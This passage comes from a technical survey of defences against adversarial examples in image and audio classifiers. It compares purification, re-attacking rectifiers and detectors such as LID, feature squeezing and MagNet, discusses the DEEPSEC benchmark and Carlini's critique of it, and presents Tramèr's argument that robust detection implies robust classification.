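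Training penalizes two errors equally. The first is the squared difference between the estimated and true alterations, where the true alteration of a clean image is zero. The second is the difference between the victim's output for the recovered image and the image's original label. This second penalty is useful because an estimate could be accurate for most pixels and still miss the few changes that determine the label. The victim's weights stay fixed throughout.

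With ResNet-50 as the victim on ImageNet, accuracy was 62.5% on the original images, 5.8% after the attacks and 52.6% after recovery. On CIFAR-10, a VGG19 victim's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 19.4%, then rose to 63.7% after recovery. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that recovery doesn't reach the original accuracy, though in one case accuracy was slightly higher after recovery (67.6%) than originally (67.3%). In that case, recovery must have corrected at least some images that the victim had originally mislabelled, which shows why accuracy and recovery rate can differ.

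Training this network requires examples of attacks and their exact alterations. The recovery tests used PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, all of which had been included in training. In a related detection test, a network trained only on Carlini-Wagner did no better than chance on PGD images. Recovery may therefore be much worse for an attack not included in training.

### Purification with diffusion models

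A diffusion model generates images by starting with noise and removing it in small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use such a model to clean images, a method they call DiffPure. They first mix the adversarial image $x'$ with random noise $z$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the victim classifies the result. A smaller $\alpha$ means more noise. For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The image keeps 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 40 brightness levels out of 255. An attack that changes each value by at most 8 levels is small in comparison, and the diffusion model tends to remove it along with the noise.

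Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images more alike. But noise also hides what the picture shows. They prove that, with high probability, the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the clean image $x$ satisfies

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma} - 1} + C_2\gamma,$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's alteration, $\gamma$ increases with the amount of noise, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on it. With no noise, $\gamma$ is zero and the limit is simply the size of the alteration. More noise raises the limit, so the purified image may end up further from the original. These results explain why an analyst should add some noise but not too much. Nie and colleagues had to find the best amount by experiment.

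A purified image may look natural but belong to the wrong class. For example, purification might turn a noisy image of a cat into a convincing image of a dog. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call this a purification error in *NADD*.

DiffPure works well when the attacker has targeted only the classifier. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, reduced the victims' accuracy to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Purifying the attacked images raised it to 89.6% and 67.0%. Accuracy on purified clean images was almost the same, at 89.0% and 67.8%, so nearly all the remaining errors would probably have occurred without an attack. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer purifier, EditorClean, which raised accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 65.6%, compared with 69.0% on purified clean images.

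DiffPure needs no examples of attacks, but it is slow. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image for DiffPure and 1.08 seconds for their own method on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 57 metres in 4.13 seconds and 15 metres in 1.08 seconds, but an insurer examining a claim could easily wait for the slower method.

### Attacking the flagged image again

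Morimoto and colleagues do not try to clean the image. Like the A²D detector, their method attacks the suspect image, but it uses the new label rather than the effort needed to reach it:

1. Record the victim's current label for the flagged image.
2. Calculate which pixel changes would most reduce the score for that label.
3. Make a small change in that direction and run the victim again.
4. Continue until the label changes, then return the new label.

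The analyst doesn't need the original image or any training examples. The method relies on attackers keeping their alterations small. If $\delta$ is the smallest alteration that changes the label of an image $x$, then reducing it even slightly restores the original label:

$$C(x + (1-\mu)\delta) = C(x) \quad \text{for a small } \mu > 0.$$

The analyst doesn't know the perturbation $\delta$. But if the victim is roughly linear near the image and only two classes have high scores, changing the image to reduce the current class's score moves it back towards the original class.

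Suppose the victim model gives a flagged image of a stop sign the logits (raw scores) in the first row below. Each step lowers the "speed limit" score by 0.1 and raises the other two by 0.05. The numbers are invented.

| Image | Speed limit | Stop | Yield | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged image | 5.00 | 4.80 | 2.00 | Speed limit |
| After one step | 4.90 | 4.85 | 2.05 | Speed limit |
| After two steps | 4.80 | 4.90 | 2.10 | Stop |

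The true class was the runner-up, so the method returns the correct label. Suppose instead that a targeted attack has pushed "stop" into third place, with scores of 5.0 for "speed limit", 4.6 for "yield" and 4.0 for "stop". After three of the same steps, the scores are 4.70, 4.75 and 4.15, so the method wrongly returns "yield".

A class in third place can still win if its score rises faster. If each step raised "stop" by 0.45 instead, the scores after two steps would be 4.8 for "speed limit", 4.7 for "yield" and 4.9 for "stop". "Stop" would pass "speed limit" first, even though it started further behind than "yield".

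### Results on images and audio

Morimoto and colleagues tested 1,000 adversarial images for each combination of attack and dataset. They used only images that the victim had originally classified correctly, so these results are true recovery rates. The table shows the rates for untargeted attacks when they used FGSM for the second attack:

| Original attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
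| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| BIM | 99.9% | 100% | 99.1% |
| DeepFool | 97.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| JSMA (changes a few influential pixels) | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| LocalSearch (needs only scores) | 93.8% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| HopSkipJump (needs only labels) | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

The LocalSearch results are surprising because this attack makes large changes. On CIFAR-10, its alterations had an average $L_2$ norm of 5.76, but the second attack moved the image into another class with a change of only 0.035. That change was almost at right angles to the original alteration, so it did little to undo it. The method recovered 91.1% of the labels while leaving the images almost as the attacker had made them. An investigator who wants to see the original photograph would still need one of the cleaning methods.

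The method also works on sound. Morimoto and colleagues attacked 1,000 recordings of ten voice commands using the table's five gradient-based attacks. They recovered at least 97.9% of the original labels for each attack.

Targeted attacks are harder to reverse. For these tests, the target was the class that the victim had ranked second, third, fourth or fifth for the clean image. The recovery rates on ImageNet, again with FGSM as the second attack, were:

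| Original attack | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.7% | 39.0% | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| BIM | 99.7% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.2% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 83.3% |
| JSMA | 99.7% | 91.4% | 87.7% | 85.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 72.8% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 51.7% |

FGSM moves the image in a straight line, and it needed a change about ten times as large to reach the fifth-ranked class as to reach the second. After a change that large, other classes may lie between the image and its original class. BIM can change direction as it goes, and its changes were only about 1.5 times as large for the fifth-ranked class as for the second.

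ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even the fifth-ranked class is a fairly easy target. An attacker who wants a particular label may have to choose one that the victim ranked far lower, and these tests do not show how well recovery would work then. They also provide little evidence about PGD attacks that use their whole budget, because the untargeted BIM images on CIFAR-10 had an average $L_2$ change of 0.27, compared with 1.74 if every value changed by 8 brightness levels.

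Re-attacking did much better than the simpler methods in Morimoto and colleagues' comparison. For FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10, it recovered 99.0% of labels, while JPEG compression recovered 9.3% and blurring 27.9%. An earlier method that removes the parts of the image most responsible for the current label recovered 58.1%. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper that used different images and model weights. Morimoto and colleagues did not test a diffusion model.

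One method they tested needs only the victim's labels, so it would suit a customer of a cloud service. It adds random noise to 25 copies of the image and takes a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, the best noise level recovered 81.8% of labels for Carlini-Wagner but only 17.0% for LocalSearch. With ten times as much noise, the rate for Carlini-Wagner fell to 14.9%, so the customer would have to choose the level carefully.

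### Clean images that reach the rectifier

Like the algorithm of Al-Afandi and Horváth, a re-attacking rectifier never returns the current label. If the detector has a false positive rate of 5%, 500 of every 10,000 clean images reach the rectifier, and it changes all 500 labels, including the correct ones. If the detector wrongly flags an unaltered stop sign, for example, the rectifier changes its label, which could cause an accident.

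Suppose 100 adversarial images arrive with those 10,000 clean ones. At an overall recovery rate of 72%, the system restores 72 labels and ruins 500. It would need about 694 adversarial images to restore as many labels as it ruins.

Morimoto and colleagues combined their method with A²D on CIFAR-10. The version of A²D that attacks using labels alone detected 77.5% of adversarial images, and the combined system restored the original labels of 74.5% of all adversarial images. It therefore recovered the labels of about 96% of the images it detected, and most failures were missed detections. The version of A²D that uses JSMA detected 95.3%, and the combined system restored 90.4%.

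The JSMA version raised false alarms on 14.3% of clean images, compared with 3.6% for the first version. In a batch of 9,900 clean and 100 adversarial images, it would restore about 16 more labels than the first version but also change about 1,060 more labels on clean images. An owner who relabels images automatically may therefore want a less sensitive detector than an owner who only uses flags to start an investigation.

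Cleaning methods do less harm when a clean image is flagged by mistake, because a cleaned image can keep its label. At the rates Zuo and Zeng found for clean images, inpainting would change only 17 to 48 of the 500 labels. The real number would probably be higher, since clean images that trigger a false alarm tend to be unusual. An owner could clean each flagged image first and re-attack it only if cleaning changes the label. This should prevent many false corrections, but it would leave the attacker's label in place whenever cleaning fails to remove the alteration.

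### Automatic relabelling or human review

A person can often recover the label better than any of these methods, because an altered stop sign still looks like a stop sign. Human reviewers can also recognize a false alarm and leave the label unchanged. In the example with 10,000 clean and 100 adversarial images, they would receive 500 false alarms and 90 real attacks. At 30 seconds per image, checking all 590 would take about five hours. An insurer could manage that, but a car approaching a junction can't wait for a reviewer.

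Because the recovered label may be wrong, the car could compare it with the current label and follow whichever calls for more caution. If a false alarm changed "stop" to "speed limit", the car would still stop. If the method returned "yield" for an altered stop sign, the car would at least slow down. But some cars would brake unnecessarily, which can also be dangerous, so the designer would have to decide how strongly the car should respond to each pair of labels.

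A human reviewer can judge whether the scratch on the car door is really minor, while the recovery analyzer estimates what label the website would have given the unaltered photograph. If the reviewer judges the damage minor and the analyzer also outputs "minor", the insurer has reason to think that the alteration changed the verdict. If the analyzer outputs "severe" instead, the website may have made an ordinary mistake or the analyzer may have failed, so the insurer would need more evidence before accusing the customer of fraud.

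## How well do analyzers do while the attacker is unaware?

Researchers who propose a detector usually choose the victims, attacks and thresholds used to test it. A detector that catches 95% of attacks in one paper may therefore be no better than one that catches 80% in another. In 2019, Ling and colleagues tried to make such comparisons fairer with DEEPSEC, a platform that runs many published attacks and defences under the same conditions. Zhang, Chang and Lee later tabulated its results for LID, feature squeezing and MagNet, three of the passive detectors described above.

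### Three detectors, two datasets

The victims were a small convolutional network for MNIST digits and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 photographs, which label 98.1% and 90.1% of clean test images correctly. The comparison covers 16 attacks, and those with an $L_\infty$ budget could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. As in the forensic setting, the attacker had full access to the victim but did not know about the detectors. Ling and colleagues tried to keep the false positive rate similar throughout, and it mostly stayed between 3% and 6%.

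The detectors caught these shares of the images that fooled the victim:

| Attack | Dataset | LID | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | MNIST | 10.3% | 96.1% | 100% |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| DeepFool | CIFAR-10 | 9.2% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | MNIST | 93.9% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 19.9% | 0.9% | 38.4% |

Each detector scores best in at least one row. MagNet has a perfect score against PGD on digits, but on photographs it catches 3.2% of PGD images and wrongly flags 4.3% of clean ones, which is worse than flagging images at random.

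LID's results nearly reverse between the datasets. On CIFAR-10, it caught at least 79% of the images from each of the ten attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget, but less than 20% from each of the five that look for a small $L_2$ change. On MNIST, it caught only about 10% of images from PGD and the similar basic iterative method, but more than 90% from Carlini-Wagner. Budget size can't explain this, since the MNIST budget was three times as large and larger changes should be easier to detect. Part of the explanation may be that LID's performance depends on how confidently the victim gives the wrong label, as Lu, Chen and Yu found.

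MagNet's decline is easier to understand. An autoencoder can rebuild a digit on a black background almost exactly, so an alteration stands out. It rebuilds photographs less accurately, and its ordinary errors can hide an attack. On CIFAR-10, MagNet still caught 99.1% of FGSM images, which had the same 0.1 budget as the PGD images. FGSM changes nearly every value by the full 0.1, while PGD can change many of them by much less.

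Feature squeezing did far worse than guessing against PGD on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.165, because it usually rated clean images as more suspicious than PGD images. PGD probably pushes an image so far into the wrong class that squeezing it hardly changes the victim's scores, whereas squeezing a clean image changes them a little. Reversing the rule, so that it flags images whose scores change unusually little, would raise the AUC for PGD to 0.835 but lower the AUC for DeepFool from 0.863 to 0.137. Flagging both unusually small and unusually large changes would cover both attacks, but clean images at either extreme would cause false alarms.

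That 0.863 is misleading, because feature squeezing caught only 1.5% of DeepFool images at the chosen threshold. Most DeepFool images get higher suspicion scores than most clean images, but a few clean images score higher still, so a threshold that flags only 3.9% of clean images is above the scores of nearly all the DeepFool images.

Feature squeezing may not be the cause of all these failures. It did far better when Xu, Evans and Qi tested it on CIFAR-10, where a median filter alone caught most successful attacks. A sound implementation with suitable settings seems unlikely to catch only 0.9% of Carlini-Wagner images on the same dataset, so either the method is very sensitive to its settings or the reimplementation had an error.

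### From detection rate to overall attack success

A detection rate describes only the attacks that fooled the victim. Zhang, Chang and Lee also calculate the overall attack success rate, which counts every attempt:

$$\text{overall attack success rate} = \text{attack success rate} \times (1 - \text{detection rate}).$$

Detection rate and overall success rate can rank attacks differently. LLC is a one-step attack that aims for the class the victim considers least likely, and ILLC repeats the step. On CIFAR-10, ILLC was the greater threat, with an overall success rate of 48.3% compared with 12.9% for LLC. Yet feature squeezing detected 51.7% of successful ILLC images and only 3.7% of successful LLC images. LLC's overall success rate was still low because LLC rarely fools the victim.

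When passive analyzers face the same attack on the same victim, the attack success rate is the same for all of them. Ranking them by the share of successful attacks they detect must therefore give the same order as ranking them by the overall rate, the share of all attempts that fool the victim and escape detection. The rankings can differ only if a defence alters the victim. Against universal perturbations on MNIST, LID detected 87.8% of successful attacks, while the modified classifier of Zhang, Chang and Lee detected only 66.7%. But the modified classifier had an overall rate of 0.1%, compared with 3.7% for LID, because so few attempts fooled it. The overall rate is therefore the better measure for comparing a hidden analyzer with a rebuilt classifier.

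The overall rate also has a flaw, because a weak attack lowers it. For FGSM on MNIST, LID missed 27% of successful images and had an overall rate of 8.2%, based on DEEPSEC's finding that FGSM fools the victim 30.4% of the time. When Zhang, Chang and Lee ran FGSM, it fooled the undefended classifier 90.4% of the time. If LID still missed 27%, the overall rate would be 24.4%, three times as high, with no change in the detector.

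### Carlini's critique of DEEPSEC

*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) found many faults in the comparison, including the weak FGSM result. Carlini, who had co-designed the Carlini-Wagner attack, wrote a new version of FGSM and fooled DEEPSEC's own MNIST model 66% of the time. DEEPSEC gives success rates of 75.6% for the basic iterative method and 82.4% for PGD, although earlier work had reached 100%. Carlini examined four attacks and one defence, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

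The defence was a form of adversarial training, so this is not direct evidence about the detectors. In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini writes that the review did not cover the other defences, and warns readers not to take this as a sign that those defences were sound.

Several of the objections bear on the detection results in particular:

- DEEPSEC gives no error bars. Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two runs of the same attack could easily differ by 10 points.
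- The budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is about three times the usual one. According to the draft, people often struggle to classify images with changes that large. LID's near-perfect score against PGD may not hold for the much fainter alterations that most researchers study.
- Ling and colleagues summarized each defence by its average over all attacks. LID's detection rates on CIFAR-10 average about 70%, but an attacker is free to use DeepFool every time and face a rate of 9.2%.
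- They also adjusted the threshold for each attack. The draft objects that an owner has to set the threshold before knowing which attack will come. Even with this help, false positive rates ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%.

The published critique leaves out the point about thresholds, but a comparison of detectors means little if their thresholds differ. Still, the largest reversals are too big for thresholds or random variation to explain. On CIFAR-10, MagNet caught more than twice as many DeepFool images as LID while flagging half as many clean ones (2.8% against 5.7%). Small differences are much less reliable. LLC succeeded on only 134 of 1,000 images, so feature squeezing's 3.7% detection rate for that attack means it caught five images.

 

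Carlini's main objection was that Ling and colleagues prepared every attack against an undefended model and then replayed it against the defences. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), a GitHub discussion thread, Carlini compares this to inventing a computer that stores its bytes in a new order and calling it more secure just because existing malware fails on it.

The owner of the DEEPSEC code replied that the paper openly assumes an attacker who knows the model completely and is unaware of any defence. The owner added that an attack adapted to a defence depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptation is the best. Carlini answered that the paper should repeat this limit in its abstract, conclusion and every general claim. A conference speaker had already cited the paper as evidence that existing defences work against white-box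 attackers.

The objection is much weaker when the analyzer is hidden. An attacker who doesn't know about the analyzer prepares images against the victim model alone, so replaying those images is the right test of the forensic setting, though not of a retrained classifier, which the attacker could attack directly. Carlini advised readers to treat the detection results only as evidence about transferred attacks, and an insurer with a secret check could accept that restriction. The faulty attacks and oversized budgets remain a problem whatever the attacker knows.

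### Later comparisons and unfamiliar attacks

Two years later, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. They tested eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The attacks included ones made with full access to the victim, by querying it, and on a substitute network. They also released their testing code and set up a website where others could add results, which makes errors of the kind Carlini found easier to catch. But the study is now five years old, and its largest images are 64 by 64 pixels.

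*Provable Adversarial Detection* recently compared a new detector with feature squeezing, MagNet and others on full ImageNet, using six attacks. The new detector did best overall, and the older methods did substantially worse on every measure. However, its designers ran the comparison, and the victim was ResNet-18, a small network by current standards. They also left out one competitor because it needs a separately trained model, which would have taken too many resources to produce for ImageNet. Comparisons at this scale can therefore favour detectors that take few resources to set up, because the others are left out.

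Even a fair comparison may overstate a detector's performance if the detector was trained on the attacks used in the test. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which describes a detector based on graphs of the victim's computation, separates three kinds of test. The first trains and tests the detector on the same attack. The second trains it on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each of them, which involves no unfamiliar attack, though it can look like a test of generalization. The third is stricter: it trains the detector only on white-box attacks and tests it on black-box ones, then does the reverse.

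Yang and colleagues evaluated FeatureLens with a version of the stricter test. They trained detectors on one of four attacks and tested them on the other three and on a mixed set, which gave 16 combinations. AaD reached at most 85.7% accuracy and HSGL at most 85.8%. FeatureLens did better, but the mixed set presumably includes some images from the training attack, so the 16 combinations are not all equally demanding.

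The choice of unfamiliar attack matters too. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detector on PGD alone, the four remaining attacks included MI-FGSM, which repeats gradient steps much as PGD does, and AutoAttack, which contains variants of PGD. Good results on those two are weak evidence that the detector would catch an attack that works differently. The other two, Carlini-Wagner and Flow, were harder tests.

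None of these experiments test whether a detector works on an unfamiliar dataset. In most of them, researchers refit the detector or its threshold for each dataset. The DEEPSEC results suggest that this refitting is necessary, and that even a refitted detector may perform quite differently on the new images.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and an analyzer catches 95% of adversarial inputs but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 5,090, of which only 95, or about 2%, would be adversarial.

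Even if the analyzer caught every attack, still only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.5% would leave only about 500 false alarms and raise the share of real ones to 16%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Zhang, Chang and Lee acknowledge that a 5% false alarm rate is too high for some applications. They retested their own method at 0.5%, but not the three passive detectors. The passive detectors already missed many attacks at around 5%, and a stricter threshold could only make them miss more.

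Bayes' rule separates what the analyzer contributes from what the investigator knew beforehand:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong an alarm is as evidence of an attack. In the example it is 95/5 = 19, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 19. The odds remain low because they start at 1 to 999. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the ratio would be 190.

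The DEEPSEC figures for CIFAR-10 give these ratios:

| Detector | Alarm as evidence of PGD | Alarm as evidence of DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 28.5 | 1.6 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| MagNet | 0.7 | 7.7 |

A ratio of 1 means that an alarm provides no evidence of an attack. A ratio below 1 means that the alarm is evidence against that kind of attack, so an alarm from feature squeezing should have made an investigator less inclined to suspect PGD. Investigators rarely know which attack to expect, so they have to average the detection rates over the plausible ones. If PGD and DeepFool were equally likely, LID would catch about 55% of attacks, and its alarms would have a ratio of 11 at a false positive rate of 5%.

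Passing the check is also evidence that an input is clean. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and the analyzer has 95% detection and 5% false alarms, an input that passes has only about one chance in 19,000 of being adversarial. But passing LID's check barely changes the odds if the attacker used DeepFool, because LID misses 91% of those images.

How much an alarm tells the owner depends on which inputs are examined. Suppose the insurer runs the 95% analyzer only on claims that an adjuster already doubts, and that one in ten of those involves an adversarial photograph. An alarm then raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 68%, or to 95% if the false positive rate is 0.5%. That could justify a full investigation, whereas an alarm on a randomly chosen claim means little.

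A second analyzer can strengthen the evidence if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, have a combined ratio of 361, which would raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 27%. But a dark or grainy photograph may well trigger both analyzers. If the second wrongly flags half of the clean images that the first flagged, its ratio falls to 1.9, and the probability after both alarms is only 3.5%. The investigator would do better to seek another kind of evidence, such as the original file from the customer's phone.

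All these calculations depend on the false positive rate, which small tests can't measure reliably. *NeuroTrace* uses 200 clean test images per attack on CIFAR-10. Even if a detector flagged none of 200 clean images, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms. The images also have to resemble those the analyzer will process in use. An insurer should therefore test the analyzer on several thousand ordinary photographs of damaged cars before treating an alarm as evidence against a customer.

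## Does detection survive an attacker who knows of the analyzer?

Many published detectors lost most of their effectiveness once attackers took them into account. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) examines 14 detectors and notes that stronger attacks later broke a number of them. An attacker who knows of the analyzer must find an input that the victim mislabels and the analyzer accepts. This is harder than fooling the victim alone, but attackers have done it against many detectors.

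Partly because of this record, some researchers now attack their own detectors before publishing. A designer has less reason than a real attacker to look for the best attack, so these tests are more likely to overstate a detector's robustness than to understate it.

### Defenders' tests of their own detectors

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their response-profile detector, which compares an image with 70 unrelated descriptions, against both kinds of attacker. These are the AUCs with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP as the victim:

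| Dataset | Attack | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.996 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flow | 0.999 | 0.769 |
| STL-10 | PGD | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| STL-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.982 | 0.814 |
| STL-10 | Flow | 0.995 | 0.841 |

The two columns come from separate experiments, so small differences would mean little, but these are large. On CIFAR-10, the detector ranks a clean image as more suspicious than an adversarial one in about 0.5% of pairs when the attacker is unaware of it, and in about 21% when the attacker is aware. Also on CIFAR-10, Flow, which bends the image, goes from the easiest of the three attacks to detect to the hardest. An owner therefore can't use results from unaware attackers to predict which attack will be hardest to detect once attackers know of the detector.

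Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the remaining performance as substantial, and it is better than that of the four simpler detectors they tested in the same way. Those detectors measure where an image's vector lies relative to the vectors of known images. Their average AUCs ranged from 0.656 to 0.693 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.648 to 0.752 on STL-10, with LID lowest on both. But an average AUC of 0.79 is a weak basis for rejecting photographs automatically.

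The published results for GraphRectify cover only attackers who know of the analyzer, so it is unknown how much that knowledge reduces detection. The attacks lowered the victim models' accuracy from 85% to 9%. GraphRectify's average AUC against them was 0.877, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that its detection accuracy at a fixed threshold was only 70.8%.

The results for individual attacks suggest that 0.877 is optimistic. FGSM takes only one step, but it was the hardest of the four attacks to detect, with an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.912 for a 100-step attack. An attack with more steps and the same aims should normally evade a detector at least as well. The extra steps in the longer attacks may have gone toward making the wrong label more secure, which the attacker does not need.

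*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) gives the clearest figures, for a detector designed specifically for attackers who know about it. The method leaves the victim unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the victim. Training repeatedly generates images that fool the victim and are hard for the verifier, and teaches the verifier to give those images their original labels. In use, the victim first labels an image. The verifier then computes its own probability for that label, and the system flags the image if this probability is unusually low for the class.

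At a 5% false positive rate, the verifier caught these shares of successful attacks by aware attackers:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD ($L_\infty$, 8 brightness levels) | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner style ($L_2$, 3.0) | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

The analyzer was trained only on PGD. Two other $L_\infty$ attacks gave almost the same results as PGD, but on CIFAR-10 and SVHN the analyzer caught fewer of the $L_2$ attack's images than flagging 5% of images at random would have.

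An alarm is also weaker evidence of an attack when the attacker knows of the analyzer. In the previous section's example of doubtful insurance claims, an alarm raised the probability of an attack from 10% to 68%. With 38.8% detection, an alarm would raise it to only 46%. For the $L_2$ attack, an alarm from the CIFAR-10 verifier would lower the probability slightly below 10%.

In all of these tests, the attacker can use the analyzer while preparing the image. A customer who has only heard that the insurer checks photographs would presumably do worse than these attackers, but better than a customer who suspects nothing.

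The verifier's design suggests why detection is so hard under these conditions. The verifier is a second classifier, and it catches an attack when the attack changes the victim's label but not the verifier's. It can therefore be a good detector only to the extent that it is a robust classifier, and the field has struggled to build robust classifiers.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

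Tramèr proves a similar result for every detector that withstands all attacks within a budget. In this proof, a detector is a classifier that can reject an input instead of labeling it. A victim and a detection analyzer together form such a detector if they output the victim's label for images that pass and "rejected" for images the analyzer flags.

Let $x$ be a clean image with true label $y$. The detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either outputs $y$ or rejects the image. Without the first condition, a detector that rejected everything would count as robust.

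From any such detector, one can build a classifier that always answers. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector returns a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

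This classifier is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ on every image where the detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$. To prove it, take such an image $x$ and an altered version $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search cannot fail, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but then

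$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

where $d$ is the distance. Every accepted image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ has the label $y$, so the classifier returns $y$.

For example, suppose images lie along a line, with an unaltered stop sign at 0 and $\epsilon = 8$. The detector may reject any other position between −8 and 8, but it never gives a wrong label there. At 9 it may label the image "speed limit". If an attacker submits the image at 4 and the detector rejects it, the classifier searches from 0 to 8, where every accepted image is labeled "stop". If the attacker had submitted the image at 5, the search would have run from 1 to 9 and might have returned "speed limit", so the guarantee covers only changes of up to 4, half of $\epsilon$.

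Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, since it takes three flipped bits to turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The classifier's second step makes it "inefficient." On a CIFAR-10 image with a search radius of 4 brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values can take about nine settings, which gives roughly $10^{2931}$ images to check. More efficient searches exist, but no known method reliably solves this optimization problem for a deep network. The construction therefore can't be used for practical tasks such as labeling traffic signs.

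Tramèr argues that the classifier matters even though it is unusable, because the construction needs no training data beyond what the detector has already used. All the extra work happens when the classifier labels an image. Current evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adversarial training can make a network robust on all of its training images, but the network is much less robust on new ones. Researchers don't know how to close that gap, even with unlimited computation. A detector that implied a far more robust classifier, even an extremely slow one, would therefore be a major discovery.

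This argument does not prove that robust detection is impossible. Someone may still find a way to use computation to gain robustness, and Tramèr leaves the question open.

The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any image within $\epsilon/2$ of one that the classifier labels differently. It loses some accuracy on clean images because it also rejects those near a boundary. Allowing a system to refuse inputs thus doubles the distance it can withstand but does little else. Provable results fit this closely. Tramèr cites a classifier that provably labels 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any change of up to 4 brightness levels, and a detector that provably handles 37% under changes of up to 8.

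### Checking 14 published claims

Readers can use the theorem to check a detection claim without running an attack. They can calculate the accuracy that the claim implies for a classifier at half the distance, and compare it with the accuracy of the best robust classifier anyone has built.

Tramèr did this for 14 detectors. Many papers give a false positive rate and the share of attacks missed, so the conversion subtracts both from 100%, along with the victim's ordinary error rate. JTLA, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues, compares an image with its nearest neighbours at each layer. On CIFAR-10, it had a false positive rate of 20% and missed 19% of attacks, and its victim mislabelled 5% of clean images. Subtracting all three leaves at least 56%. The true figure could be higher, because an image with two of these problems is subtracted twice.

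These are the results for four detectors described in earlier sections:

| Detector | Dataset | Claimed distance $\epsilon$ | Implied accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 ($L_2$) | at least 99% | 72% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 ($L_2$) | at least 56% | 10% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet | 2/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 68% | 55% |
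| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 ($L_2$) | at least 67% | 54% |

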